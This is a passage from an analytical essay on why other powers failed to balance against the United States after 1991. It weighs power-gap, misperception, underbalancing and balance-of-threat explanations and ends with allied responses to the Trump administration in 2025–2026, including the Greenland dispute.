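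Wohlforth gave no number for the threshold at which a leading state becomes too powerful to balance. He held that it varies from one system to another, and that it is lower when the leader lies overseas and the other powers are crowded together. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2008) asks scholars to separate the effects of unipolarity from the peculiarities of the United States, and its location is one of those peculiarities. Wohlforth believed that the American lead was large enough to survive even if the country had been in the middle of Eurasia, but nobody can check this with only one modern case.

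Wohlforth's wording in Ikenberry's volume creates a worse problem. He says there that calling a system unipolar means the leader is strong enough to make balancing prohibitively costly. That makes it true by definition that balancing is prohibitively costly in a unipolar system, so no evidence could count against the claim. Ikenberry and colleagues, including Wohlforth, later avoided this circularity by defining unipolarity through resources alone, though they too gave no figure.

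The argument did better as a forecast. After the attacks of September 2001, Wohlforth predicted that even a much more assertive American policy would not cause the major powers to combine against the United States. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and Layne suggested the following year that the war might mark the start of serious balancing. No military coalition followed, so Wohlforth's risky prediction was right. But its success does not show that the power gap prevented a coalition, because anyone who thought that American allies felt safe or benefited from the alliance could have made the same forecast.

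### Unable or unwilling?

The gap in military spending cannot settle whether American power was too great to balance, because the gap resulted partly from the other powers' choices. The American share of military spending rose after 1991 partly because several of them were saving money. A government that decides not to arm will look weak afterwards, but that later weakness does not explain its decision.

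Economic output is a better guide to what these states could have done. In 2006, the United States spent about $529 billion on its forces. The next table uses Brooks and Wohlforth's figures for that year to calculate what share of their output other states would have had to spend to match that amount.

| Group | Combined output | Share spent on the military | Share needed to equal American spending |
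|---|---|---|---|
| China and Russia | $3.6 trillion | 2.3% | 15% |
| Japan, Germany, France and Britain | $11.9 trillion | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| All six | $15.5 trillion | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| United States | $13.2 trillion | 4.0% | (already there) |

The power gap is a good explanation for why China and Russia did not balance against the United States, because neither could realistically have matched it. Their money bought more than exchange rates suggest, but spending 15 percent of output on their militaries would still have been a crushing burden, and the Soviet Union had recently collapsed after devoting an even larger share to its armed forces.

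American power is a poor explanation for why the four American allies failed to balance. Together they could have equalled American military spending by devoting 4.5 percent of their output to it, only half a percentage point more than the United States did. Equal spending in one year would not have bought equal forces, since the United States had decades of weapons, bases and experience behind it, and the four would have wasted some of the money on duplication. These obstacles would have made catching up slow and expensive, but they do not explain why nobody started, or why the Europeans and Japanese let their spending stay so low. Simms goes further and writes that the European Union, China and others could together have mustered the economic power to balance "without difficulty". That surely understates the difficulty, but they did have the means to balance.

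Brooks and Wohlforth argue against attributing the missing coalition to a lack of motive, because states have balanced even when their survival was not in question, as long as they could afford to. France challenged Britain overseas three times between 1754 and 1801, although Britain's army was too small to conquer France. Germany later built a battle fleet largely out of a desire for status and independence. The Soviet Union kept competing with the United States in the late 1970s, when it had some 10,000 deliverable nuclear warheads and little reason to fear invasion. Brooks and Wohlforth infer that Russia and China would probably balance against the United States today if the cost were low enough.

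That inference seems fair for Russia and China, but it does not extend to the allies, because France, Germany and the Soviet Union were rivals of the leading state in these cases and did not depend on it for protection. The examples show that a state may balance without fearing conquest, but not that Germany or Japan after 1991 wanted more independence badly enough to triple its military budget.

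Brooks and Wohlforth also define balancing so narrowly that it looks rarer than it was. They grant that China was modernising its forces and could create new problems for the American navy near its coast, but they decline to call this balancing because the effort was too small to affect America's overall military lead. This judges an attempt by its result. A weaker state that buys missiles to keep American ships at a distance is trying to check American power, even if it could never challenge the United States in the Atlantic. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a set of replies in *Foreign Affairs* to a later article of theirs, one critic similarly argues that a country needs enough "good enough" technology to influence major decisions, and need not be the best at everything. By the usual definition, China was already balancing internally, though it lacked allies.

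### Why a stronger China found few partners

The size of the American lead was probably not the main obstacle to a coalition. If it had been, a coalition should have become easier to form as the lead shrank. China's output was a fifth of America's in 2006, and it has since risen so far that scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar; *The End of the American Era* argues that it is not. Yet among the second-tier powers, only Russia has moved firmly to China's side. Japan, which could have added the most to a coalition, has tightened its alliance with the United States.

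Local rivalry explains the lack of a balancing coalition much better than the power gap does. In the invented example, every state was equally willing to join, but joining a coalition led by China would mean strengthening the neighbour that some members fear most. If the strongest state has 100 units of power, all five other states are needed to balance it. If two of those five fear China in this way, and their chance of joining is 30 percent instead of 80 percent, the chance of a full coalition falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent. Growth in the leading challenger can even weaken the coalition, if each unit of power it gains drives away more than one unit of support.

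Brooks and Wohlforth expected something like this in 2002. They wrote that China could not escape its geography, because it had neighbours with both the motive and the ability to balance against it. Defenders of American dominance have since become less confident about that ability. According to the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, they argue that China's neighbours are not strong enough to hold it in check by themselves, so American forces have to stay. The two views have different implications for American policy, but both suggest that America's partners will want to keep their alliances, especially if they cannot manage China alone.

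China may also have had less to gain from partners than earlier challengers did. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023, *The Myth of Multipolarity*) observe that before 1945 the great powers were roughly matched, and statesmen constantly calculated how a change of alliance would affect the balance. The states below the United States and China are now too small or too poor to match them, so adding one to either side changes its total power much less. This is true of total power, but a war over Taiwan would depend heavily on who could use nearby airfields and ports. Japan's bases would be worth far more to either side than its share of world output suggests, and China has failed to get Japan to deny them to the Americans.

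## Did governments misjudge American power or fail to agree on a response?

Explanations based on the size of the American lead, or on China's wary neighbours, assume that governments judged the distribution of power roughly correctly and could act on that judgment. In *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, Rose (1998) reviewed several books that drop these assumptions and named their approach neoclassical realism. Neoclassical realists accept that a state's power shapes its foreign policy in the long run, but they point out that leaders can misread the balance of power and that a divided or fragile government may be unable to respond even when it reads the balance correctly. In principle, either problem could have kept a coalition from forming after 1991.

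### Russia before 1914 and the Soviet Union after 1945

After Russia lost a war to Japan and had a revolution in 1905, German planners hardly counted it as a threat for some time. By 1914 they feared it more than any other power. Russia was building railways towards the German frontier with French loans, and its new army programme was to add nearly half a million men by 1917. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that July that Russia grew and grew and weighed on Germany like a nightmare. Some German generals wanted war soon, while they thought they could still win it. Within weeks of the war's outbreak, the Germans had destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg. Russia's government collapsed in 1917, the year they had expected the country to be most dangerous.

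Wohlforth examined leaders' estimates of power in *The Perception of Power* (1987), long before he wrote about unipolarity. Scholars had spent more than twenty years testing whether equal or unequal power leads to war, usually with statistics compiled long after the events. The statesmen of 1914 did not have those statistics, and their opinion of Russia changed much faster than its population or economy. *The Missing Link* tries to reconstruct what German leaders believed between 1871 and 1914. It adjusts the capability figures in line with findings from psychology, then checks the results against diplomatic documents.

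Wohlforth's later book *The Elusive Balance* traces American and Soviet estimates of power through the Cold War. The two governments measured power differently. After 1945 the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe and the prestige of having defeated the German army, while the United States had the atomic bomb and by far the world's largest economy. Each thought the other was claiming more than its strength justified, and crises such as those over Berlin were partly attempts to find out who was right. Economic estimates were also poor. In the 1980s the CIA put Soviet output at about half the American level, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later put it at about a third.

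In these cases, governments mostly overestimated a rival's power, which gave them more reason to arm. Misperception can explain why no coalition formed against the United States only if the second-tier powers either underestimated American power and saw no need to act, or overestimated it so badly that they gave up.

### When Japan was going to overtake America

Many people underrated the United States around 1990. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* had become a bestseller in 1988 partly because it seemed to foretell American decline, and most Americans told pollsters in 1989 that Japan was the world's leading economic power. Japan's output was then only a little over half of America's, but it had grown so fast in dollar terms that extending the 1980s trend would have put Japan ahead of the United States around 2011.

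Much of that growth came from the rise of the yen after 1985, which made the same Japanese goods worth more dollars. Share and land prices had also risen far beyond what the economy could support. The Tokyo stock market lost more than 60 percent of its value between the end of 1989 and August 1992. By 2006, Japan's output was only about a third of America's.

A government that believed American power was declining had little reason to balance against it, since the gap would close by itself. China and Russia held a similar view. In April 1997 their presidents signed a joint declaration that welcomed a multipolar world as if it were already emerging. Misperception may therefore explain some of the inaction of the early 1990s.

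Misjudgment explains much less after that, because opinion about American power swung widely while European defence policy did not. By 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, was calling the United States a "hyperpower". After the financial crisis of 2008 many people again thought it was in decline, and in 2012 most respondents in Britain, France and Germany told the Pew Research Center that China was the leading economy, although American output was still nearly twice as large. Europeans should have spent more once America looked overwhelming if underrating it had held them back, or when it seemed to weaken if they had thought it too strong to resist. European defence budgets fell as a share of output in both periods.

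China fits the misperception account better. In 1999 the United States led NATO's air war against Serbia and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Chinese analysts then debated whether multipolarity was as close as they had thought, and many decided that American dominance would last longer. China stepped up its work on weapons to use against American forces. But the bombing also made the United States look more hostile, so it is unclear from this episode whether Beijing was reacting to a new estimate of American power or of American intentions.

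### Counting steel, output and people

Showing that a government misjudged American power requires an accurate measure of that power, and scholars disagree about how to calculate one. Political scientists have most often used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars and states going back to 1816. CINC averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with 20 percent of the world's population and urban population, and 5 percent of each of the other four, would score 10 percent.

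This was reasonable for an age of steel and mass armies. By 2000, Tellis and colleagues, in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, were responding to a suspicion that the bases of power had changed too much for the old indices to work. CINC's results since 1970 support that suspicion. It ranks the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, and China above the United States from the mid-1990s, so if it were right, there would be no unipolarity to explain.

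Total output is simpler and gives more believable rankings, but it doesn't deduct what a country must spend on keeping its people alive. Maddison estimates that in 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output and Britain about a twentieth. Twenty years later Britain defeated China in the First Opium War. Most of China's output went to feeding hundreds of millions of people, which left little for a navy.

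The political scientist Michael Beckley developed a measure to address this problem in *The Power of Nations* (2018). According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his 2018 book, he wants a balance sheet that subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets. Nobody has full accounts of this kind covering two centuries, so as a shortcut he multiplies economic output by output per person. He took the idea from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*. Output per person is a proxy for both how much a country has left after its costs and how efficiently its forces fight.

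Suppose two states each produce $20 trillion a year, but one has 0.3 billion people and the other 1.4 billion. Output per head is about $66,700 in the smaller state and $14,300 in the larger one, so the smaller state scores about 4.7 times as high (1.4 divided by 0.3) on Beckley's index. The larger state would need to produce about $43 trillion to match that score. A larger population lowers a state's score on Beckley's index if output stays the same, whereas it raises the score in CINC.

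Germany and Russia in 1913 came close to this example. By Maddison's estimates, they produced almost the same amount, but Russia had about 2.4 times as many people, so Germany scores roughly two and a half times as high on this measure. If Bethmann Hollweg had thought in these terms, he might have worried less about Russia, though Germany also had to fight France and Britain.

Beckley tested how well each measure predicted the winners of wars and lesser military disputes involving great powers over the past two hundred years. His index did better than the gross measures, which deduct no costs. He also reran statistical studies from leading journals with his index in place of the usual measures, and it fitted the data better in most of them.

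These results are good evidence that population can be a burden as well as an asset, but weaker evidence that the index measures power in general. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns against treating power as the same as success in using it, since few would say that the United States was weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s. The losing side may have cared less about the outcome. The sample is also unusual because governments that clearly expect to lose tend to give way before a dispute becomes a war.

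Kitchen objects more broadly that anyone who combines different resources into one score must choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. Beckley's index has only one weight to choose, but it counts output twice, which magnifies any error. Kitchen notes that Nigeria's measured output rose by 89 percent when the country revised its statistics in 2014. On Beckley's measure, that revision alone would have made Nigeria about 3.6 times as powerful.

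Even so, the index's result for 2006 is too lopsided to be a statistical accident. By the output figures that Brooks and Wohlforth used, China and Russia together produced 27 percent as much as the United States, but their index scores add up to only about 2 percent of the American score. Those figures use market exchange rates, which understate Chinese output, but doubling China's output would raise the combined score only to about 5 percent. The scores of four American allies, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, add up to around 70 percent. By Beckley's measure, the American lead over its rivals therefore looks much larger than it does by output, and American allies hold even more of the capacity to balance.

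Beckley uses the index to argue that people underrate the American lead today. The Strategy Bridge uses it to argue that China is a stronger rival than any the United States faced in the twentieth century. Both claims can be true because the Soviet Union also scored poorly on the index.

### France's failure against Hitler

The other explanation is that governments saw the danger but could not agree or act. Underbalancing means responding too weakly or too late to a threat that calls for balancing. The political scientist Randall Schweller set out a theory of it in an article, *Unanswered Threats* (2004), and a 2006 book of the same name. The book's definition, quoted in Herrington's *Review* (2012), requires a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" and a state whose efforts are essential to deter or defeat it.

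Schweller names four conditions that make balancing more likely, and France in the 1930s lacked all of them. One is elite consensus, which means that leading politicians and officials agree that a threat exists and on how to respond. French leaders were split into three camps over Hitler. Optimists thought he was bluffing, realists thought only the threat of war would stop him, and pessimists agreed that he was dangerous but would have let him take Eastern Europe in return for peace in the West.

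Elite cohesion is different from agreement about a threat, because politicians who see the same foreign danger may still hate each other too much to cooperate. In the 1930s, much of the French right feared communism at least as much as it feared Germany. France signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1935 but never added the military agreement that would have made it useful.

Social cohesion means that citizens accept one another and their institutions enough to make sacrifices for them. In February 1934 right-wing demonstrators fought the police outside the French parliament, and in 1936 strikes closed factories across the country.

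Government vulnerability, the last of the four, is the risk that leaders will lose office. France changed prime minister thirty-five times between the wars. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, a caretaker government was in charge and an election was seven weeks away. The army advised that a serious response would require mobilisation, and the cabinet only protested.

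According to Schweller, disagreements among the elite mainly reduce a state's willingness to balance, while a divided society and an insecure government reduce its ability to raise troops and money. Neorealists usually take that ability for granted. Waltz counts a country's steel and population toward its power, but a government that is afraid to tax or conscript cannot turn those resources into military forces.

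The French case is persuasive but imperfect. The socialist prime minister Léon Blum began a large rearmament programme in September 1936, when the country was as divided as ever. France in the decades before 1914 should be a better test, because its rival stayed the same while its domestic politics changed. Schweller argues that quarrels over the Church and the monarchy kept France from balancing effectively against Germany until they eased in about 1898. But France had already concluded its alliance with Russia by 1894, and no other French move did as much to check Germany.

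Britain poses a different problem for Schweller's theory. Its government had a secure majority in the 1930s, and its leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat, yet they put social and economic stability ahead of rearmament. They strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences, but the army, which might have helped France, stayed small. Schweller concludes that consensus is not sufficient for balancing. He is right, but a theory with four conditions, five causal paths and only a few cases can easily be made to fit whatever happened.

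### Weak defence in stable democracies

The results of European and Japanese defence policy from 1991 to 2021 look much like underbalancing. Germany spent about 2.5 percent of its output on defence in 1990 and 1.2 percent in 2014. It had more than 2,000 modern Leopard 2 tanks at the end of the Cold War and kept only a few hundred. In 2011, several European air forces ran short of precision bombs within weeks of attacking Libya, a weak opponent just across the Mediterranean. Japan adopted a defence spending ceiling of 1 percent of output in 1976 and formally dropped it a decade later, but its spending stayed close to that level for another thirty-five years.

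Schweller's conditions explain this poorly. Germany had three chancellors between 1991 and December 2021, fewer than the number of prime ministers France had in several single years of the 1930s. Its main parties worked together easily and twice governed together under Angela Merkel before 2014. There was also a broad consensus in favour of a small army.

Government vulnerability does not seem to explain Japan's restraint. Japan had six prime ministers between September 2006 and December 2012, and then Shinzo Abe governed for nearly eight years with large majorities. Abe wanted a stronger military, raised its budget every year and widened the circumstances in which it could fight, but military spending stayed at about 1 percent of output. If insecure leaders had been the obstacle, Japan should have moved much further under Abe.

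Greece fits Schweller's theory least well. Its economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008, its governments changed repeatedly, and crowds fought the police in Athens. On Schweller's account it should have been among the weakest spenders in Europe, but it spent more than 2 percent of its output on defence every year, a larger share than most of NATO. This was partly because much of the money went on soldiers' pay, which is politically hard to cut, but mainly because Greeks thought they might have to fight Turkey.

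Events in 2022 also suggest that Germany and Japan could have spent more on defence all along. Within about three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German parliament amended the constitution to allow a special defence fund of €100 billion. In December Japan's government decided to raise defence and related spending to 2 percent of output by 2027, even though the prime minister's approval ratings had slumped. Both governments had become more afraid, Germany's of Russia and Japan's mainly of China, but neither country had become more cohesive. European rearmament has gone much further since 2025.

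### A threat that most governments did not see

A more basic objection to explaining the missing coalition by underbalancing is that the concept presupposes a threat, and most of these governments saw none in the United States. Their failure to balance therefore wasn't underbalancing, however divided their domestic politics were. French politicians who opposed rearmament in 1936 were taking a side in a real argument about Germany. There was no similar argument about America in Berlin or Tokyo in the 1990s, because no serious party proposed arming against it.

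Schweller does not apply the theory to this case. Herrington quotes him as writing that other states may not balance against a hegemon because they are too weak and, more importantly, because they see their well-being as "inextricably tied up with the well-being of the hegemon". Herrington objects that a hegemon should not exist at all if balance-of-power theory is right, and suggests that underbalancing may help to create one. That idea is interesting for Qin's conquest of its neighbours, but it doesn't fit 1991, because the Soviet Union had balanced against the United States with enormous effort before it collapsed.

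A neorealist could reply that the Europeans and Japanese should have seen a threat, since nobody can guarantee how a dominant state will behave. But then their failure to balance would come from misjudging American intentions, and the four conditions would not help explain it.

Underbalancing fits better where the supposed threat was a state other than the United States, such as Russia. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Germany raised its military spending only to about 1.5 percent of output by 2021 and agreed to a second gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic. Even this case may not meet Schweller's definition, which requires that a state's own efforts be essential. American troops and nuclear weapons protected Europe, so a German finance minister could reasonably think that Germany's own efforts were not essential.

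Schweller's theory explains Russia in the 1990s better than it explains any other second-tier power. Politicians from liberals to communists objected to NATO's expansion, so they at least perceived a threat, but the state could do little about it. President Boris Yeltsin had tanks fire on the parliament building in 1993. The army lost a war in Chechnya, a part of Russia, and often went unpaid. Tax collection broke down, and the government defaulted on its debts in 1998. Vladimir Putin later brought regional governors and business magnates under control, and Russia began a major rearmament programme around 2011. Higher oil prices paid for much of it, so stronger government was not the only cause.

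## Did other states believe America meant them no harm?

In the 1990s the United States could have defeated any of its allies in a war, yet hardly anyone in Berlin or Tokyo worried that it would attack them. The best-known explanation is Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, which he developed in the 1980s to explain Cold War alliances. According to the theory, states balance against threats, not against power as such. A very strong state can therefore avoid a hostile coalition if others don't fear it, even though a much weaker state can provoke one.

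When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the states that joined forces to drive it out were far stronger together than Iraq was, which is hard to explain if states combine only to match a superior power. As Walt (2026) recalls in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, the United States had more total power than the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but most major and medium powers sided with the United States because the Soviet army was close to many of them and Soviet leaders openly wanted to spread communism.

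### What makes a state threatening

Walt's theory has four components. Power means a state's total resources. Proximity matters because states find it harder to use force far from home. Offensive capability covers forces suited to attacking other countries and an ideology that might spread and bring down their governments. The last is perceived intentions, the most alarming of which are to take land or to decide who governs elsewhere.

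Walt applied the theory to the United States in a chapter of Ikenberry's volume. He argued that American power gave other states some reason to worry, but distance reassured them, as it had with earlier sea powers. Distance also made the United States a convenient referee among neighbours who distrusted one another. Walt quotes a European diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

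American soldiers in Germany and South Korea were there to defend the host country and threatened few others, but the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999 showed that American aircraft could hit targets almost anywhere. Walt even counts missile defence as threatening, since a country that could stop incoming missiles would have less to fear from retaliation. The United States was sometimes self-righteous and quick to use force, but it wanted no more territory, and none of the major powers seemed to expect it to attempt conquest.

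Perceived intentions largely explain why Japan and China, both an ocean away from the United States, responded to it so differently. In March 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The Japanese took the deployment as evidence that their ally kept its promises, but Chinese leaders saw a foreign power ready to fight over land they regarded as theirs.

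Russia, Iran and North Korea also had reasons to distrust the United States. NATO took in former Soviet allies and bombed Serbia over Russian objections. In January 2002 President George W. Bush named Iran and North Korea alongside Iraq as an "axis of evil", and in March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. This history helps explain why these governments, along with China's, resisted American power more actively than Germany's or Japan's did.

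Walt argues that the allies stayed because of institutional inertia, a wish to insure against an uncertain future, the good bargain that American protection offered, and the fact that Washington directed its worst impulses at others. Only the last reason is about intentions. The bargain is about what the allies gained, and inertia would keep an alliance going whatever its members thought of one another. Walt claimed in 2002 that his theory incorporates most of the rival explanations, but that breadth makes it hard to distinguish from them.

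### Why the promises were believable

Any dominant state can claim good intentions, so it has to give others a reason to believe it. John Ikenberry argued that the United States had done this by limiting its own freedom of action. His *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, published in the winter of 1998–99, argues that neorealists expected Western alliances to decay because they underestimated how far institutions bind their members.

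The argument starts in 1945, when the United States held about half of the world's wealth. Its weaker partners feared that it would dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry compares the solution to a constitution. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winners can't use the army or the tax office to destroy it, so losing is temporary and bearable. The post-war institutions similarly limited what the strongest state could do with its advantages.

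A dominant state can gain from accepting such limits. If its leaders expect its lead to shrink, they can establish lasting rules that favour it while it is still strong enough to shape them. Willing partners are also easier to lead than resentful ones, whom the leader must constantly bribe or punish. The partners get better terms immediately and some protection against both of their fears.

Ikenberry thought American domestic politics made the bargain more credible. Congress, the press and the opposition party argue about foreign policy in public, so sudden changes are less likely to catch allies unprepared, and foreign governments and companies can lobby in Washington almost as Americans do. He pointed to Japan, which the Clinton administration pressed in 1993 to accept numerical targets for imports. Japan was in an economic slump and relied on American troops, but it largely held out, with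 help from European protests.

In the same volume, Walt doubted that institutions could hold the allies together once their interests diverged. By 2001 the Bush administration had turned against the Kyoto climate agreement, the treaty creating an international criminal court and the treaty limiting missile defences. That autumn an American official said Washington would not run the war in Afghanistan through NATO because the fewer people it relied on, "the fewer permissions you have to get". The United States had accepted limits when it needed help against the Soviet Union, but Walt saw no reason for it to keep accepting them afterwards. He was probably too pessimistic about the next twenty years, but he correctly identified America's willingness to accept limits as the weak point.

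### Owen on shared liberalism

John Owen (2001) argues in *Transnational Liberalism and U.S. Primacy* that the less politically liberal a state is, the more it will balance against the United States. States use force to make others do what they want, so a government that already wants the same kind of society as the Americans has little to fear from them.

In his chapter of Ikenberry's volume, Owen gives examples of people in one country who saw the same foreign power differently. Most Czechoslovaks feared Germany in 1938, but most of the country's ethnic Germans did not. In 1948, non-communist Czechoslovaks feared the Soviet Union, while local communists helped it take control.

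The 1990s fit Owen's argument well. Between 1995 and 1999 China's military spending rose by 47 percent after inflation, by his figures, while Britain's fell by 6 percent. Chinese leaders had crushed a democracy movement in 1989 and had good reason to think Americans wanted them out of office. Russia was friendliest to the West when liberals ran its foreign policy in the early 1990s, and it grew more hostile as they lost influence. But NATO also expanded and fought a war over Kosovo in those years, which could have both hardened Russian policy and weakened the liberals.

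Shared liberalism can't be necessary for friendship with the United States. Mao Zedong welcomed President Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972 without giving up his communism, because both men feared the Soviet Union. Owen allows for such cases by saying that ideology matters less when a government faces a serious foreign danger. That is sensible, but it makes ideology secondary to threat, which is close to Walt's view.

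### Two objections to trusting intentions

Neorealists reply to all three men that intentions can change, a point Waltz had already made. Walt partly agrees. He calls bandwagoning with a powerful state risky because it requires "trust in its continued benevolence". America's allies had trusted America in this way for decades, and many had cut their armies while doing so.

The other objection is that analysts often infer how threatened a state felt from the response that the threat is supposed to explain. If Germany does not arm against the United States, an analyst can conclude that it felt safe, and then cite that feeling as the reason it does not arm. Walt admits that nobody has found a valid way to combine his four components of threat into a single measure, which leaves room for this circular reasoning.

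Judging how threatened a government felt requires evidence other than its alliances and budgets. Such evidence exists for China in the 1990s, when Chinese military officials wrote openly that American "hegemonism" was the main security problem in the world. There is also good evidence for Denmark, one of America's most loyal allies. In December 2025, before the worst of Denmark's quarrel with Washington, Danish military intelligence warned that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies".

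### What changed in 2025

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 was close to a natural experiment. Over the next two years, America's share of world power changed little and its geography stayed the same, but the president openly wanted things from allies that none of his recent predecessors had wanted.

Trump called for Canada to become the 51st American state, talked of taking back the Panama Canal and demanded Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. In January 2026 his administration threatened to take Greenland by force and to impose tariffs on European countries that opposed him. Allies that pleased Washington in other ways gained little protection. On 26 January a senior Pentagon official praised South Korea as a "model ally", and the next day Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on it from 15 to 25 percent because its parliament had not yet approved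 a trade deal (Tabatabai and Drennan, *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, 2026).

The most widely quoted reply came from Mark Carney, who owed his election as Canada's prime minister in April 2025 largely to public anger at Trump. His Liberal Party had been 25 points behind before the threats began. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Carney described "a rupture in the world order" and warned that economic integration can become "the source of your subordination". He cited the Czech dissident Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window to stay out of trouble. Carney thought countries like Canada had done much the same by praising an international order whose rules the strong often ignored. He proposed that middle-sized countries stop competing for the great powers' favour and "combine to create a third path with impact".

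Three days later Walt argued that friendly states were at last starting to balance against the United States, and that his theory had predicted it. He cited allies that were distancing themselves from Washington and making new arrangements with one another, and Carney's visit to Beijing a few days before the Davos speech.

In *The Predatory Hegemon* (*Foreign Affairs*, March/April 2026), Walt explains more fully what had changed. He defines a predatory hegemon as a dominant state that tries to come out ahead of its partner in every deal, with allies as well as rivals. If the United States were such a state, it would prefer a deal in which it gains 2 and its partner loses 1 to a deal in which it gains 3 and its partner gains 5, even though the first deal is worse for both countries. Walt contrasts this with the Cold War, when American leaders often let allies gain more because they wanted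 strong partners against the Soviet Union.

He expected such a policy to fail slowly, as allies found other partners and rivals took advantage. But he also wrote that the United States was "not about to face a vast countervailing coalition", because it was too strong and too well placed. This claim is more modest than the January article's title suggests, and later evidence supports it better.

### Balancing, hedging or accommodation?

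Much of the argument about 2025 and 2026 comes from calling every unfriendly act balancing. Balancing requires arms or alliances meant to check American power. A state hedges when it keeps other options open to depend less on the United States, and accommodates when it concedes something in the hope of better treatment. The table sorts the main allied responses into these categories. It draws on Walt, on Tabatabai and Drennan, and on two articles from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank: *Will U.S. Allies Succeed in Hedging Against the United States?* (2026) and *Middle Powers Take Center Stage*.

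| Response | Best description |
|---|---|
| The EU considers $108 billion in retaliatory tariffs over Greenland (January 2026) | Balancing, but only by economic means |
| Canada and Denmark sign an Arctic defence agreement (2026) | Between balancing and hedging |
| Canada gives priority to its own arms makers and reconsiders an order for 88 American F-35 fighters | Hedging |
| The EU agrees trade deals with India and with the South American bloc Mercosur | Hedging |
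| Carney and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, seek better trade terms in Beijing | Hedging |
| Portugal rules out buying F-35s in spring 2025 and changes its mind by the end of the year | Hedging, then accommodation |
| The EU, Japan and South Korea accept American terms on trade (2025) | Accommodation |
| Denmark and Greenland approve a security agreement with the United States (November 2026) | Accommodation |
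| European states rearm and take over American tasks in NATO | Balancing against Russia, hedging towards America |

The nearest thing to military balancing came in January 2026, when several European countries briefly sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland at Denmark's invitation. The soldiers could not have stopped an American landing, but they would have made one much more embarrassing. Some European officials believe that this kind of unity and the threat of retaliation made Trump back down. If so, they achieved more than flattery had the previous year, when South Korea's president gave him a gold crown. The Canadian-Danish agreement was also a response to an American threat, but both countries remained American allies in NATO.

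### Whom is Europe arming against?

European rearmament is the largest of these responses and the easiest to misread, because the governments that raised their budgets were doing what the Americans had asked. NATO members promised in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of their output on defence and related needs by 2035, a figure Trump had demanded. A year later, according to CNA's *Europe accelerates defence push amid security threats and uncertain US commitment* (2026), Washington was conducting a six-month review of whether the Europeans were taking primary responsibility for their own security.

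The Europeans were also preparing for the Americans to leave. In May 2026 the United States told its allies that it would commit fewer forces to NATO in a crisis. By early July the Europeans were set to fill almost all of the gaps, according to a source quoted in Siebold's *Europeans to fill almost all gaps left by US* (2026). In October Washington suspended its remaining aid to Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missile attacks.

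Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, expect Russia to remain the main danger to Europe whether or not there is a ceasefire in Ukraine. They compare three ways of organising Europe's defence: a NATO in which Europeans supply most of the conventional forces and the United States still provides nuclear protection, a defence union run by the EU, and a looser coalition that includes Ukraine. All three are designed to cope with less American help rather than to resist American forces. The journalist Michael Weiss goes a little further in *Europe's Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump* (2026) and calls for a European-run bloc, but he still wants it "separable but not separate" from NATO, a formula the alliance adopted in 1996.

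Ikenberry distinguishes between the fear of American domination and the fear of American abandonment. A state that fears domination wants American troops to go home, while one that fears abandonment wants them to stay and may buy American weapons and praise the American president to keep them. Both fears lead to higher defence budgets, so we can't tell from the budgets alone which fear a state has. Most European governments have tried to keep the Americans in Europe, which suggests that they fear abandonment more. Denmark had reason to fear both because it had Greenland to protect.

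This also explains why the same governments are arming themselves while making concessions to the United States. The Europeans want their own weapons industry, but they also want American cooperation over Ukraine, and Trump expects them to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of American equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that they could lose his support if they made a serious effort to buy European weapons instead.

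### Greenland as the hardest case

The demand for Greenland should have driven an ally to balance more than any other recent American act. In Walt's theory, a desire for other people's territory is among the most threatening intentions. In January he also argued that nobody can accommodate a predator who treats every concession as an invitation to ask for more.

Denmark still accommodated the United States. In September 2026 Trump announced a deal that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security" in Greenland, and Danish and Greenlandic leaders were cautiously optimistic about it, as CBS News reported in *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* (2026). The deal's text, the White House's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), amends and supplements an April 1951 defence agreement that already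 gave American forces wide access to the island.

Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November, according to ABC News' *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it unanimously on 19 November, according to Jacobsen and Little's *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict* (2026). Trump's description suggested something close to a transfer of the island, but Euronews' *Greenland deal* (2026) explained that Greenland was not being handed over.

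Denmark therefore kept its territory, with help from the other Europeans, who had stood together in January. But it ended the dispute by making a new security agreement with the country that had threatened it. Walt allows that weak states sometimes give way, and Denmark has only about six million people, so the outcome doesn't refute him. But it counts against his claim that accommodation was bound to fail, at least until Trump or a successor asks for more.

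### The limits of leaving

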